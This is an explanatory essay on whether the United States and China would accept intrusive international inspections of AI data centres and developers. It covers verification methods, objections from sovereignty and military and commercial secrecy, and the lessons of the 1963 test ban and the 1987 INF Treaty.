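# Would the United States and China Accept Intrusive AI Inspections?

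## What the most intrusive AI inspections would involve

In an AI inspection, foreign or international officials would visit a site where a company or government builds or runs artificial intelligence. They would have agreed rights of access and would carry out verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether the host state is keeping an agreement. No AI treaty provides for such visits today. Researchers have drafted several that would, mostly aimed at the largest concentrations of computing power. Most of that computing power is in the United States and China, and no outsider can force either country to admit inspectors.

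### Frontier AI and where it is made

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work that produces them. A model begins as a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers to improve the program's answers. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a set of files. Anyone who copies the files has the model, without needing the data, staff or months of work used to produce it.

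All this takes processing power, or compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its median estimate is that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and training, and the other half went to inference, which means running finished models for users.

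Treaty drafters like compute because they can measure it in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, so they use the size of the training run as a stand-in. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 of them, and by 2024 several governments were converging on 10^26 as the threshold for extra scrutiny. Training compute has since become a less exact stand-in for capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes large gains from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which a limit on training alone would miss.

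A treaty built this way would affect very few countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, updated in August 2026, the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models.

Even if both countries had equal inspection rights, far more inspectors would go to the United States than to China. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Huawei's large AI site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. American officials expect the gap to widen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent forecast that the United States would have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028, according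 to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

### Inside the data centre and the laboratory

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten ways to check compliance with an AI treaty. Five are national technical means, such as satellite imagery and customs data, which a state can use to monitor another remotely without its help. Two depend on features built into chips. The other three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which need the host's permission. Factory inspections would fall mainly on Taiwan, where one company makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States and China would feel the intrusion mainly at data centres and developers' offices.

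The simplest inspection task is counting chips. Wasil and colleagues would give each AI chip a unique identifier, and inspectors would match the identifiers against a declared inventory and look for tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add cameras to show that declared chips have not been moved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review, rates physical inspection as usable now, though labour-intensive.

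Counting a site's chips establishes how much computing it could do, and therefore the maximum size of any training run there. Suppose an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand such chips would need about 290 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and a hundred thousand would need 29. For a small site, the count alone may be nearly enough to rule out a run that large. It can't rule one out for a fleet the size of OpenAI's, which would pass the threshold in under two days if it could work as one machine.

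Even a count of chips would reveal sensitive information. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures, puts China at about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of its computing power, since many of its chips are weaker models. Inspectors would have to record each chip's type, which would show them exactly how far behind China is. They might also learn where the chips came from. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Checking identifiers could expose individual smuggled chips, so this inspection may be among the least welcome in Beijing, even though it is the least technical on the list.

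Inspectors would use usage logs to check what the chips had been doing. In a method specialists call compute accounting, they would take all the chip-hours available in a period, subtract those the host can show went to permitted work, and see whether the remainder could hide a violation. On the same assumptions as before, a site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. To rule out a secret run of 10^26 operations, inspectors would have to account for a little over two-thirds of the site's chip-hours. For OpenAI's whole fleet, they would have to account for more than 98%. Big developers would therefore face some extra intrusion because they have more chips, even if negotiators did not ask for it.

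Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the obvious ways to cheat. Scher and Thiergart propose checking the logs by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which means handing over the code and data for that sample. Even accurate logs reveal who the customers are, when a new model entered training, and how the owner divides its machines between research and sales.

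Inspectors could also attach monitoring equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, describes two main kinds. Analog sensors record physical quantities such as power use. They show how hard the chips are working but not what they are working on, and a small operation could go undetected within their margin of error. Network taps copy the data that chips send one another. A tap gives a full view of code and data exchanges, so in principle it can show that a cluster ran only the declared job. It also exposes the training method, users' data and potentially the model's weights. Baker and colleagues want mutually vetted devices to analyse the data confidentially, but they list both the taps and the analysis as unfinished research.

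Inspectors would read code and training records at the developer's offices to confirm that staff ran the authorised program and carried out the promised safety tests. This evidence is weaker than in nuclear arms control, where inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent for detecting a harmful system before it does harm. A reviewer could confirm that a company ran the agreed tests and still not know whether the model was dangerous. The reviewer would also have seen the company's algorithms, its choice of data and its records of failed experiments, which may be as useful to a competitor as records of successful ones.

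Interviews with staff need no new technology and can reveal things that no instrument records, such as a second team in another building. Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear, since it depends on how many people know of a violation and how well they lie. The host would also worry that a foreign government would learn which engineers are important and which of them are unhappy.

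The most intrusive measure is to station inspectors on site permanently, which Wasil and colleagues call continuous monitoring. The inspectors would be there to catch tampering between checks, but they would also see every delivery, building extension and breakdown. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat a control regime based on ongoing physical access to the chips as technically sufficient. The regime also includes cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared jobs, and it requires the operator to switch off any hardware whose use nobody can verify.

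Inspections would also have to deal with undeclared sites. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI's public search had located the buildings for just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. These gaps explain the interest in challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, whether or not the host has declared it. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include challenge inspections and seven include on-site inspectors of some kind.

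*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring against active deception. The scale's designers judge that level not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. If they are right, an early treaty would probably need more inspectors in more places than a later one.

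### Three reasons to refuse

Most of these papers examine whether inspections would work if states allowed them. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty and commercial friction out of their analysis. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board does expect resistance from states that see inspection as a danger to their systems or as meddling in their domestic affairs. It calls the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that shows compliance can also expose secrets and weaknesses.

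The objection from sovereignty runs like this:

1. A state decides for itself who may exercise official power on its territory. How firmly Beijing holds to this is visible in its dealings with American audit inspectors and export-control officers.
2. Heavy AI inspection gives such power to foreigners, who could arrive at short notice, demand records, question citizens and keep machines switched off. The INF Treaty of 1987 put Soviet and American inspectors at the gates of each other's missile plants, so it tests whether a great power can live with that.
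3. A strong state can get most of what it wants from a treaty without giving up this power. The 1963 test ban relied on outside monitoring alone, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the five recognised nuclear powers to accept no inspections at home. Both are evidence for this premise.

The argument that a strong state should refuse inspections is weak for AI because it assumes the state can do without inspectors. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from the way it shakes the ground, but a training run produces no such signal. Baker and colleagues also note that finding a data centre is much easier than knowing what it does. A state that keeps inspectors out of its own buildings will therefore also have to guess what is happening inside its rival's.

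Military secrecy makes a stronger case:

1. The machines and models under inspection also do defence and intelligence work, or could do so quickly. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded its main shared cloud contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which own AI data centres on a huge scale.
2. A check thorough enough to verify training will reveal that work as well. A tap that copies everything copies the military jobs too.
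3. The inspectors report to the very rival that the work is aimed at. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors made up to 18 visits a year to each other's nuclear forces, so two rivals did once accept this. China, with the smaller arsenal, declined to join talks on a successor.
4. A state can leave a treaty, but it cannot make the other side forget what it saw.

On this argument, states should keep inspectors away from anything military, either by refusing the treaty or by adding a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes such activities from the treaty's obligations. States have often chosen the exemption in existing AI agreements. Agencies generally run classified work in separate facilities, so an ordinary commercial data center may hold less of it than the argument about shared machines implies. But both kinds of facility often use the same models, and if the treaty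 didn't cover the separate ones, each side would have an obvious place to carry out a forbidden run.

The commercial objection belongs to companies before it belongs to governments:

1. Much of an AI company's value lies in its weights and training methods. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone, largely to produce and run such models.
2. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so the owner may never notice.
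3. Inspectors, or equipment they install, would have to come close to this material, and developers have struggled to protect it even without visitors. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, the one meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Resisting a capable state takes the fifth.
4. The loss would fall on private firms that signed nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into private plants, while talks on a similar system for biological weapons collapsed in 2001 with industry's secrets among the issues. Between them they test whether companies can block a treaty or learn to live with one.

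Arms control has tended to treat leaks of trade secrets as a lesser problem than leaks that endanger security, according to Baker and colleagues. That distinction is less clear for AI, because stolen model weights would give a rival state both a product and a possible weapon. Shared buildings add to the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines from cloud companies, and SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, so an inspector checking one developer could be among machines used by several.

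All three objections rely on the premise that an inspector cannot confirm compliance without learning much more. Engineers are working on designs that disclose less. Inspectors can count chips without seeing weights or code, so a state can accept some inspections without accepting the most intrusive ones.

### From a promise to an open gate

Accepting inspections can mean four things. A government may accept them in principle by saying that any serious agreement needs verification, which requires almost nothing of it. It may sign a treaty, which forces it to settle the number of visits, the length of notice and which rooms inspectors may enter. It may ratify the treaty, which takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate in the United States and a decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in China. Finally, it may admit inspectors when a particular team asks to enter a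 particular building, perhaps during a crisis.

A state can stall at any stage of this process for decades. Wasil and colleagues cite the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has detailed procedures for on-site inspections of areas up to 1,000 square kilometres. The United States and China signed it in 1996, but neither has ratified it. The treaty has never entered into force, so no state can yet request an inspection under it.

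Each objection matters most at a different stage. Concerns about sovereignty can stop a government from signing an agreement. Concerns about commercial secrecy are most likely to block one during ratification, when companies can lobby. Baker and colleagues describe how technology lobbyists helped reverse a push for AI regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict rules would cause America to lose its lead to China, and they see a similar retreat from stricter proposals in Beijing. Military secrecy may not become an obstacle until inspectors name a building they want to enter.

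Inspectors may need access to a site that a private company controls. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the US government would need legal power to make companies admit foreign inspectors. Nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty could allow the same. A government that expects to refuse an inspection one day therefore has a reason not to ratify the treaty.

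## The 1963 test ban and the price of being inspected

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for five years over a ban on all nuclear tests. By early 1963, their best-known disagreement was over how many inspections to allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August still allowed underground tests, the only kind that inspectors were needed to check.

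### Three inspections or seven

The talks ran alongside an informal pause in testing. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of American dealings with rivals, describes how Moscow proposed a halt in March 1958 and how the pause began seven months later, after many hurried tests. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

Meanwhile the negotiators haggled over the number of inspections. In August 1960, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 a year and the Soviet Union countered with three. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew even those, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In late 1962 Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets believed afterward that Washington would accept two to four inspections,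 while Dean maintained that the figure had been eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept the lower "offer". In his reply, published by The American Presidency Project, Kennedy corrected the number and pointed out that eight to ten was already well below the earlier American demand for twelve to twenty.

By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly proposed 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a news story in Papers Past.

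The argument was about visits because underground tests were hard to identify from abroad. Other countries could detect explosions in the air or the sea without entering Soviet territory, but an underground explosion reached their instruments only as a tremor, which seismologists could not always tell from an earthquake. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the official American view that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In the student newspaper's own view, recent advances in detection had made the demand for visits look unwarranted.

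In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested resolving the dispute over inspections with automatic recording stations, or "black boxes", on each side's territory. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, replied that these could not replace visits by inspectors, because Americans knew so little about Soviet earthquakes. Kennedy told Khrushchev that two or three boxes would be far too few. Both exchanges appear in the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the US State Department's digest of its records on the talks.

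An illustrative calculation suggests that four extra visits a year could matter. Suppose instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test site with three visits and a 53% chance with seven, though the calculation doesn't show whether 53% is enough.

Khrushchev often said that more than three visits would amount to spying, and American officials privately thought the worry was real. The Office of the Historian's *200. Editorial Note* quotes a telegram from Llewellyn Thompson, who left his post as ambassador in Moscow in July 1962. Thompson wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, and probably cared even more about concealing how weak he was. Thompson expected him to accept one or two inspections a year at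 most, and probably none.

Washington mainly feared that the Soviet Union would cheat without being caught. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, disliked the limits on testing themselves. They had argued that even the informal pause in testing was delaying new weapons and endangering the country.

The two sides disagreed about more than the number of visits. The Americans wanted a single administrator to run the worldwide detection system, while the Soviets wanted a three-man board and, at one stage, a veto over every inspection. In late 1961 the Soviets insisted that general disarmament had to come before any inspection, and they later sought a non-aggression pact alongside the test ban. In 1962 Britain proposed a plan with fewer inspections. Kennedy was fairly sure the Soviets would reject it, and considered going along with it so that they would take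 the blame.

On 15 July 1963, as the last round opened in Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer to allow two or three inspections. The negotiators turned to an American and British draft from the year before, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They initialled the treaty ten days later, and the Senate approved it by 80 to 19. Leaving out underground tests also suited the American military. By August, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were preparing a new series of larger underground tests.

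### When an inspection is worth accepting

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes states' refusal to admit inspectors to the transparency-security trade-off. States often say they won't disarm because the other side might cheat, but Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete. A state that means to comply could prove it by allowing inspections. Since arms races are expensive, both sides would be better off with a well-inspected treaty, even if they hated each other.

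Their model is a repeated game between a state that might arm and a rival that might answer with an arms race or a war. In each round the first state chooses whether to admit monitors and whether to arm in secret. A simplified version needs four quantities, all from the inspected state's point of view:

- *p* is the chance that monitoring detects cheating in time for the other side to respond.
- *G* is the gain from mutual restraint, which the state loses if the other side catches it cheating.
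- *T* is the extra gain from cheating successfully.
- *L(p)* is the harm from information that leaks when monitoring is thorough enough to give a detection chance of *p*.

A state that complies gets *G* − *L(p)*. A state that cheats gets *G* + *T* if it escapes detection and nothing if it doesn't, and it suffers the leak either way, so on average it gets (1 − *p*)(*G* + *T*) − *L(p)*. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as *p* is at least *T*/(*G* + *T*). The state will accept the inspections in the first place only if the leak costs it no more than the treaty is worth. An agreement needs some level of inspection that meets both requirements:

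*p* ≥ *T*/(*G* + *T*) and *L(p)* ≤ *G*

The second limit is slightly different in Coe and Vaynman's full model, where inspection becomes too revealing once the *inspecting* state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned, through attacking or arming, than by keeping the bargain. In both versions, the first requirement sets a minimum for inspection and the second sets a maximum, and the minimum may be higher than the maximum.

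In a purely illustrative case, restraint is worth 10 to the inspected state and successful cheating is worth a further 15. Monitoring must then catch cheating at least 60% of the time. If the harm from the leak is 12 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of detection, the state can tolerate any *p* up to 83%. Both sides can therefore accept any chance of detection from 60% to 83%, and they can bargain over where in that range to settle.

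Suppose the gain and the temptation stay the same, but the inspectors have to walk through buildings full of other secrets, so the loss from leaks is 25 × *p*. The state can now tolerate at most a 40% chance of detection. Its rival still needs 60%, so no number of visits will satisfy them both. They fail to agree although both would prefer restraint, and this can happen even if neither plans to cheat.

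Satellites can make a treaty possible again in the second case. If the rival can already detect 30% of violations from outside, inspections have to supply only the other 30 percentage points. The harm from the leak is then 7.5 on the same scale, which is less than 10. If outside monitoring alone reached 60%, no inspections would be needed, as with the three environments in the 1963 treaty.

In the original model, a deal would always be possible if inspection leaked nothing, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the state could accept more inspection. In the simplified version, *T*/(*G* + *T*) stays below 100% as long as restraint is worth something. Engineering work on AI inspections that disclose less could therefore matter a great deal.

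### Where AI data centres fall

How much information an inspection leaks depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts 24 weapons technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. When this is hard, inspectors need more access for the same chance of detection. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When use is wide, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. Some technologies moved on these scales over time, so the 24 produced 29 cases.

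| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: agreements with few obstacles from the technology | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements with no inspections, or with inspections confined to set places |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: narrow agreements, some with deep inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

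The nuclear case shows that states will sometimes let inspectors examine a technology that is hard to judge from outside. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But nuclear plants tend to be separate from other facilities, so a visitor to one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

Satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from weapons. In the 1960s American intelligence could distinguish a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly easily. By the late 1970s a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies relied on satellites for much of their work. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find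 a way to prove it wasn't a weapon. The Reagan administration acknowledged that inspections might settle such questions, but judged the risk of disclosure unacceptable.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner of the table the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall there. They describe the obstacles to controlling AI as insurmountable. They held the same view two years later in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which proposed a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems instead of limiting AI itself.

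Vaynman and Volpe's prediction about AI extrapolates beyond their evidence. The 24 technologies they studied are complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They deliberately left out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that mainly improve other weapons. AI chips and models arguably belong in those excluded categories.

It also concerns *military* AI. Inspectors would not have to separate military from civilian work under a treaty that covered every training run above a certain size. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar way around the problem for the 1930s, when governments couldn't agree on limits for armies partly because civilian vehicles were so easy to convert to military use. The great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles and relied on spies to check, but they would have had to give up civilian cars and trucks too. Capping all large-scale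 AI has roughly the same problem.

Where a data centre falls on the scales depends on what the treaty limits. Large sites are easy to see, which is why the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers computing power easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Under a cap on their size or number, big data centres would therefore fall near warships in the table, because outsiders can see them but their owners wouldn't want inspectors inside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections.

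A rule about what the chips compute falls in or very near the dead zone. An operator can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one by loading different software, with little or no change visible by satellite. The same machines may do military work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing sites between fixed missiles, which are easy to monitor, and biotechnology, which is not. An inspector who checked chips, networks and workloads could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

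The comparison with warships is less encouraging because AI can be developed faster. A battleship took years to build, so a rival who spotted one under construction had time to respond. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the faster a state can arm, the more closely the other side has to watch it. A training run may last only weeks, and a company can copy the finished weights much faster.

Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to harm a closed state more than an open one, because foreigners would learn things that a free press would already have reported in an open state. They expect less harm where civilian firms own the sites and the military doesn't use them. American data centres meet the condition on ownership better than the one on military use.

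### Who decides what is adequate

Even if engineers agreed on the exact chance of detecting a violation, governments would still have to decide whether it was high enough. Nancy Gallagher, a scholar of arms control, made this argument in a history of nuclear verification, and Daley applies it to AI. Experts can measure an instrument's detection limits and false-alarm rate, but how much of the remaining risk a country should accept is a political judgement.

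One dispute in the test-ban talks was over cavity decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. The effect was real, but a state could exploit it in secret only if it had suitable rock, dug an enormous hole without anyone noticing, and contained the other traces of the explosion. Opponents of a treaty assumed that a cheater could manage most of this and said that any remaining possibility of cheating was reason enough to reject a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard this would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the science.

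Coe and Vaynman have considered this argument, and they think domestic politics becomes an obstacle only because extra inspection leaks secrets. In their view, hawks and doves disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspection leaked nothing, the doves could agree to as much of it as the hawks wanted.

Their own condition still leaves considerable room for Gallagher's argument. In the first illustrative case, monitoring had to catch at least 60% of cheating, and the state could tolerate a detection rate of up to 83%. If hawks persuade the government that successful cheating would be worth 60 to the other side, rather than the 15 officials had estimated, the required detection rate rises to 86%. That is more than the state can tolerate, so the treaty fails. The instruments and the secrets are the same, but the estimate of how dangerous the rival would become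 has changed, and seismologists can't measure that danger.

The American demand fell from 20 inspections to seven in less than three years. Better seismology probably explains part of the drop. But Daley notes that neither seven nor three came from a technical expert, and both look more like bargaining positions than measurements.

Negotiators on AI would likewise have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, with what probability and how soon. A government that didn't want a treaty could always describe one more way to hide chips. Daley expects concern about espionage and demands for certainty to make each other worse.

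### Does the theory explain refusals?

Coe and Vaynman have some evidence of what governments feared that is separate from the refusals themselves. Their theory would be empty without it, because if a state's refusal of inspection were the only sign of a damaging leak, blaming the refusal on the leak would only restate it.

Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the obstruction happened at presidential palaces and at sites of the security service that guarded Saddam, where a leak would have done the most harm. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow the government.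 Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. This precedent is a problem for the suggestion that an AI treaty should treat a refused inspection as a sign of guilt.

Britain's internal papers from the early 1930s also show that the Admiralty, which ran the navy, opposed inspections because they might reveal that stocks of war material had become dangerously low. The minister in charge of it spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about what their ally France would conclude if it saw the shortages. China, whose chips are weaker, might have a similar reason to keep inspectors from counting them.

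Comparing two sets of missile talks gives the theory a harder test. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missile forces, with extensive inspections, and the talks failed. Eight years later the SALT I agreement limited similar forces with no inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the reconnaissance satellites that came into use in between. Their strongest evidence is that satellites could count launchers but not missiles, and the negotiators chose to limit launchers. Hostility alone wouldn't predict that choice. The theory can also account for agreements with inspections, such as the INF Treaty of 1987, which came after negotiators had reduced what inspectors would see.

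This comparison has weaknesses. In their article's appendix, Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which was reason enough to refuse. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the same success partly to a change in the rockets. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in silos and no longer looked like space launchers. With one failure and one success, it is hard to know how much each cause contributed.

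The evidence on Soviet motives is also weaker than the evidence on Iraqi or British ones, and much of it comes from American officials describing what they thought Khrushchev wanted. The same appendix reports that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad. Soviet refusals of such offers are little evidence of whether a deal was possible.

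Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to upset it. SALT I counts against this view, unless "meaningful" excludes it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, gives more weight to why adversaries would negotiate at all. That is a fair criticism of the condition, which takes the gain from restraint, *G*, as given. If a government expects to win the race, or its generals want to keep testing, *G* may be close to zero or even negative, and even inspections that leaked nothing would not produce a treaty.

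The theory fits the timing in 1963 least well. In December 1962 Khrushchev was willing to accept two to four inspection visits a year. By April the West was reportedly asking for slightly more than four, but in July Khrushchev refused any. It is hard to see what three visits could have revealed that summer that they wouldn't have revealed in the winter, so either he had come to see less gain in a full ban or the earlier offer was never firm.

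The theory explains what the treaty covered much better. The United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which they could monitor from outside each other's territory, but not underground tests, which required on-site inspections. If Washington and Beijing followed the same pattern, their first AI agreement would limit large data centres, which they can count by satellite, but not the programs running inside them.

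## The INF Treaty and the first resident inspectors

On 8 December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments had failed in 1963 to agree on a handful of inspections a year. Now, to verify the ban, Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the gates of a rocket plant, and American inspectors moved to a closed city near the Urals to watch a missile plant.

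The negotiations began because of the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit most West European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union. In 1979 NATO responded by deciding to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe while offering talks. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) describes how the talks opened in 1981, broke down in 1983 when the first American missiles arrived, and resumed in 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that year, wanted calmer relations with the West so that he could reform the Soviet system. His government may also have believed that the Pershing II could reach Moscow. It preferred giving up all its own missiles of this class to letting the Americans keep theirs, so it had a strong reason to accept inspections to get the treaty.

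### The American retreat from unlimited inspection

In March 1987 American negotiators proposed inspections at "any time and place". The Soviet Union had rejected strict inspection for years, and the negotiators were surprised when it accepted, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington group that publishes declassified records. In April Gorbachev offered George Shultz, the American secretary of state, deeper inspections than the United States was prepared for.

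Bohlen and colleagues are less impressed by the Soviet position. They write that the Soviets professed as much interest in verification as the Americans did, but offered no concrete ideas of their own and often tried to scale back American ones. Both accounts may be right, because Gorbachev could accept inspections in principle without giving up much as long as nobody had named a specific building to inspect.

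His acceptance created a problem for Washington, because Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in America. In August the Americans presented a much smaller plan in Geneva. It allowed far fewer surprise visits and dropped the idea of stationing inspectors at missile plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*.

The State Department explained that the treaty had changed. In July Gorbachev had agreed to abolish the missiles everywhere, while the earlier plan would have left each side 100 warheads. Under a total ban the factories would have to close, so nobody would need to watch them. A spokeswoman, Phyllis Oakley, said the United States "has not softened or backed off its verification inspection measures". Other officials said the cuts removed provisions Moscow could have used to spy on Western facilities unrelated to arms control. Defense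 Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the Soviets must not use verification "to acquire a great deal more of our technology". European governments that had agreed to host American missiles had also raised questions about inspections on their territory.

Oakley's argument was reasonable, since a ban is easier to police than a quota. But a week after the signing, Paul Nitze, a presidential adviser who had led the American delegation in the early talks, openly gave the other reason. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a file of papers on the treaty, includes his speech. Nitze said that only inspections at any time and anywhere, with no possibility of refusal, offered any hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had hidden no missiles. He added that giving Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States was not in the country's interests.

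Washington may have made the March offer, like some earlier ones, expecting Moscow to refuse, which would explain the American surprise. This time Moscow accepted and Washington pulled back.

Within about three months, a technical problem led the Americans to put inspectors at the plants back into their plan. A plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. The two missiles had almost identical first stages. The negotiators learned of this only in the final weeks, and Bohlen and colleagues think the treaty would have failed if the negotiators had found no way to handle it. Moscow did not intend to close a plant that made a legal missile, so the Americans wanted to monitor what left it.

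On 24 November, in the last minutes of the last negotiating session, the Soviets accepted an American offer to open plants in the United States to inspection in return for access to comparable Soviet ones. "They thought we were just bluffing," a senior American official told the Los Angeles Times (*San Diego Plant Apparently Included*, 1987). The official said the Soviets had expected Washington to drop its demand for access rather than let Soviet inspectors in.

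### What the inspectors did

The two sides first exchanged lists of the missiles, launchers and sites that the treaty covered. The Soviet list had 133 facilities and the American list about 30. General Roland Lajoie led the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon set up in January 1988 to carry out the inspections. He pointed out in *The INF Treaty* that this was not an "anyplace, anytime" arrangement, because his teams could visit only the listed facilities.

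Inspectors made four kinds of short-term visits. The figures below run up to June 1994 and come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

| Inspection | Purpose | By the United States | By the Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers in the first two months | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | 137 | 109 |
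| Closeout | Confirm that a site had stopped work on these missiles | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Revisit listed sites, including closed ones, until 2001 | 105 | 105 |

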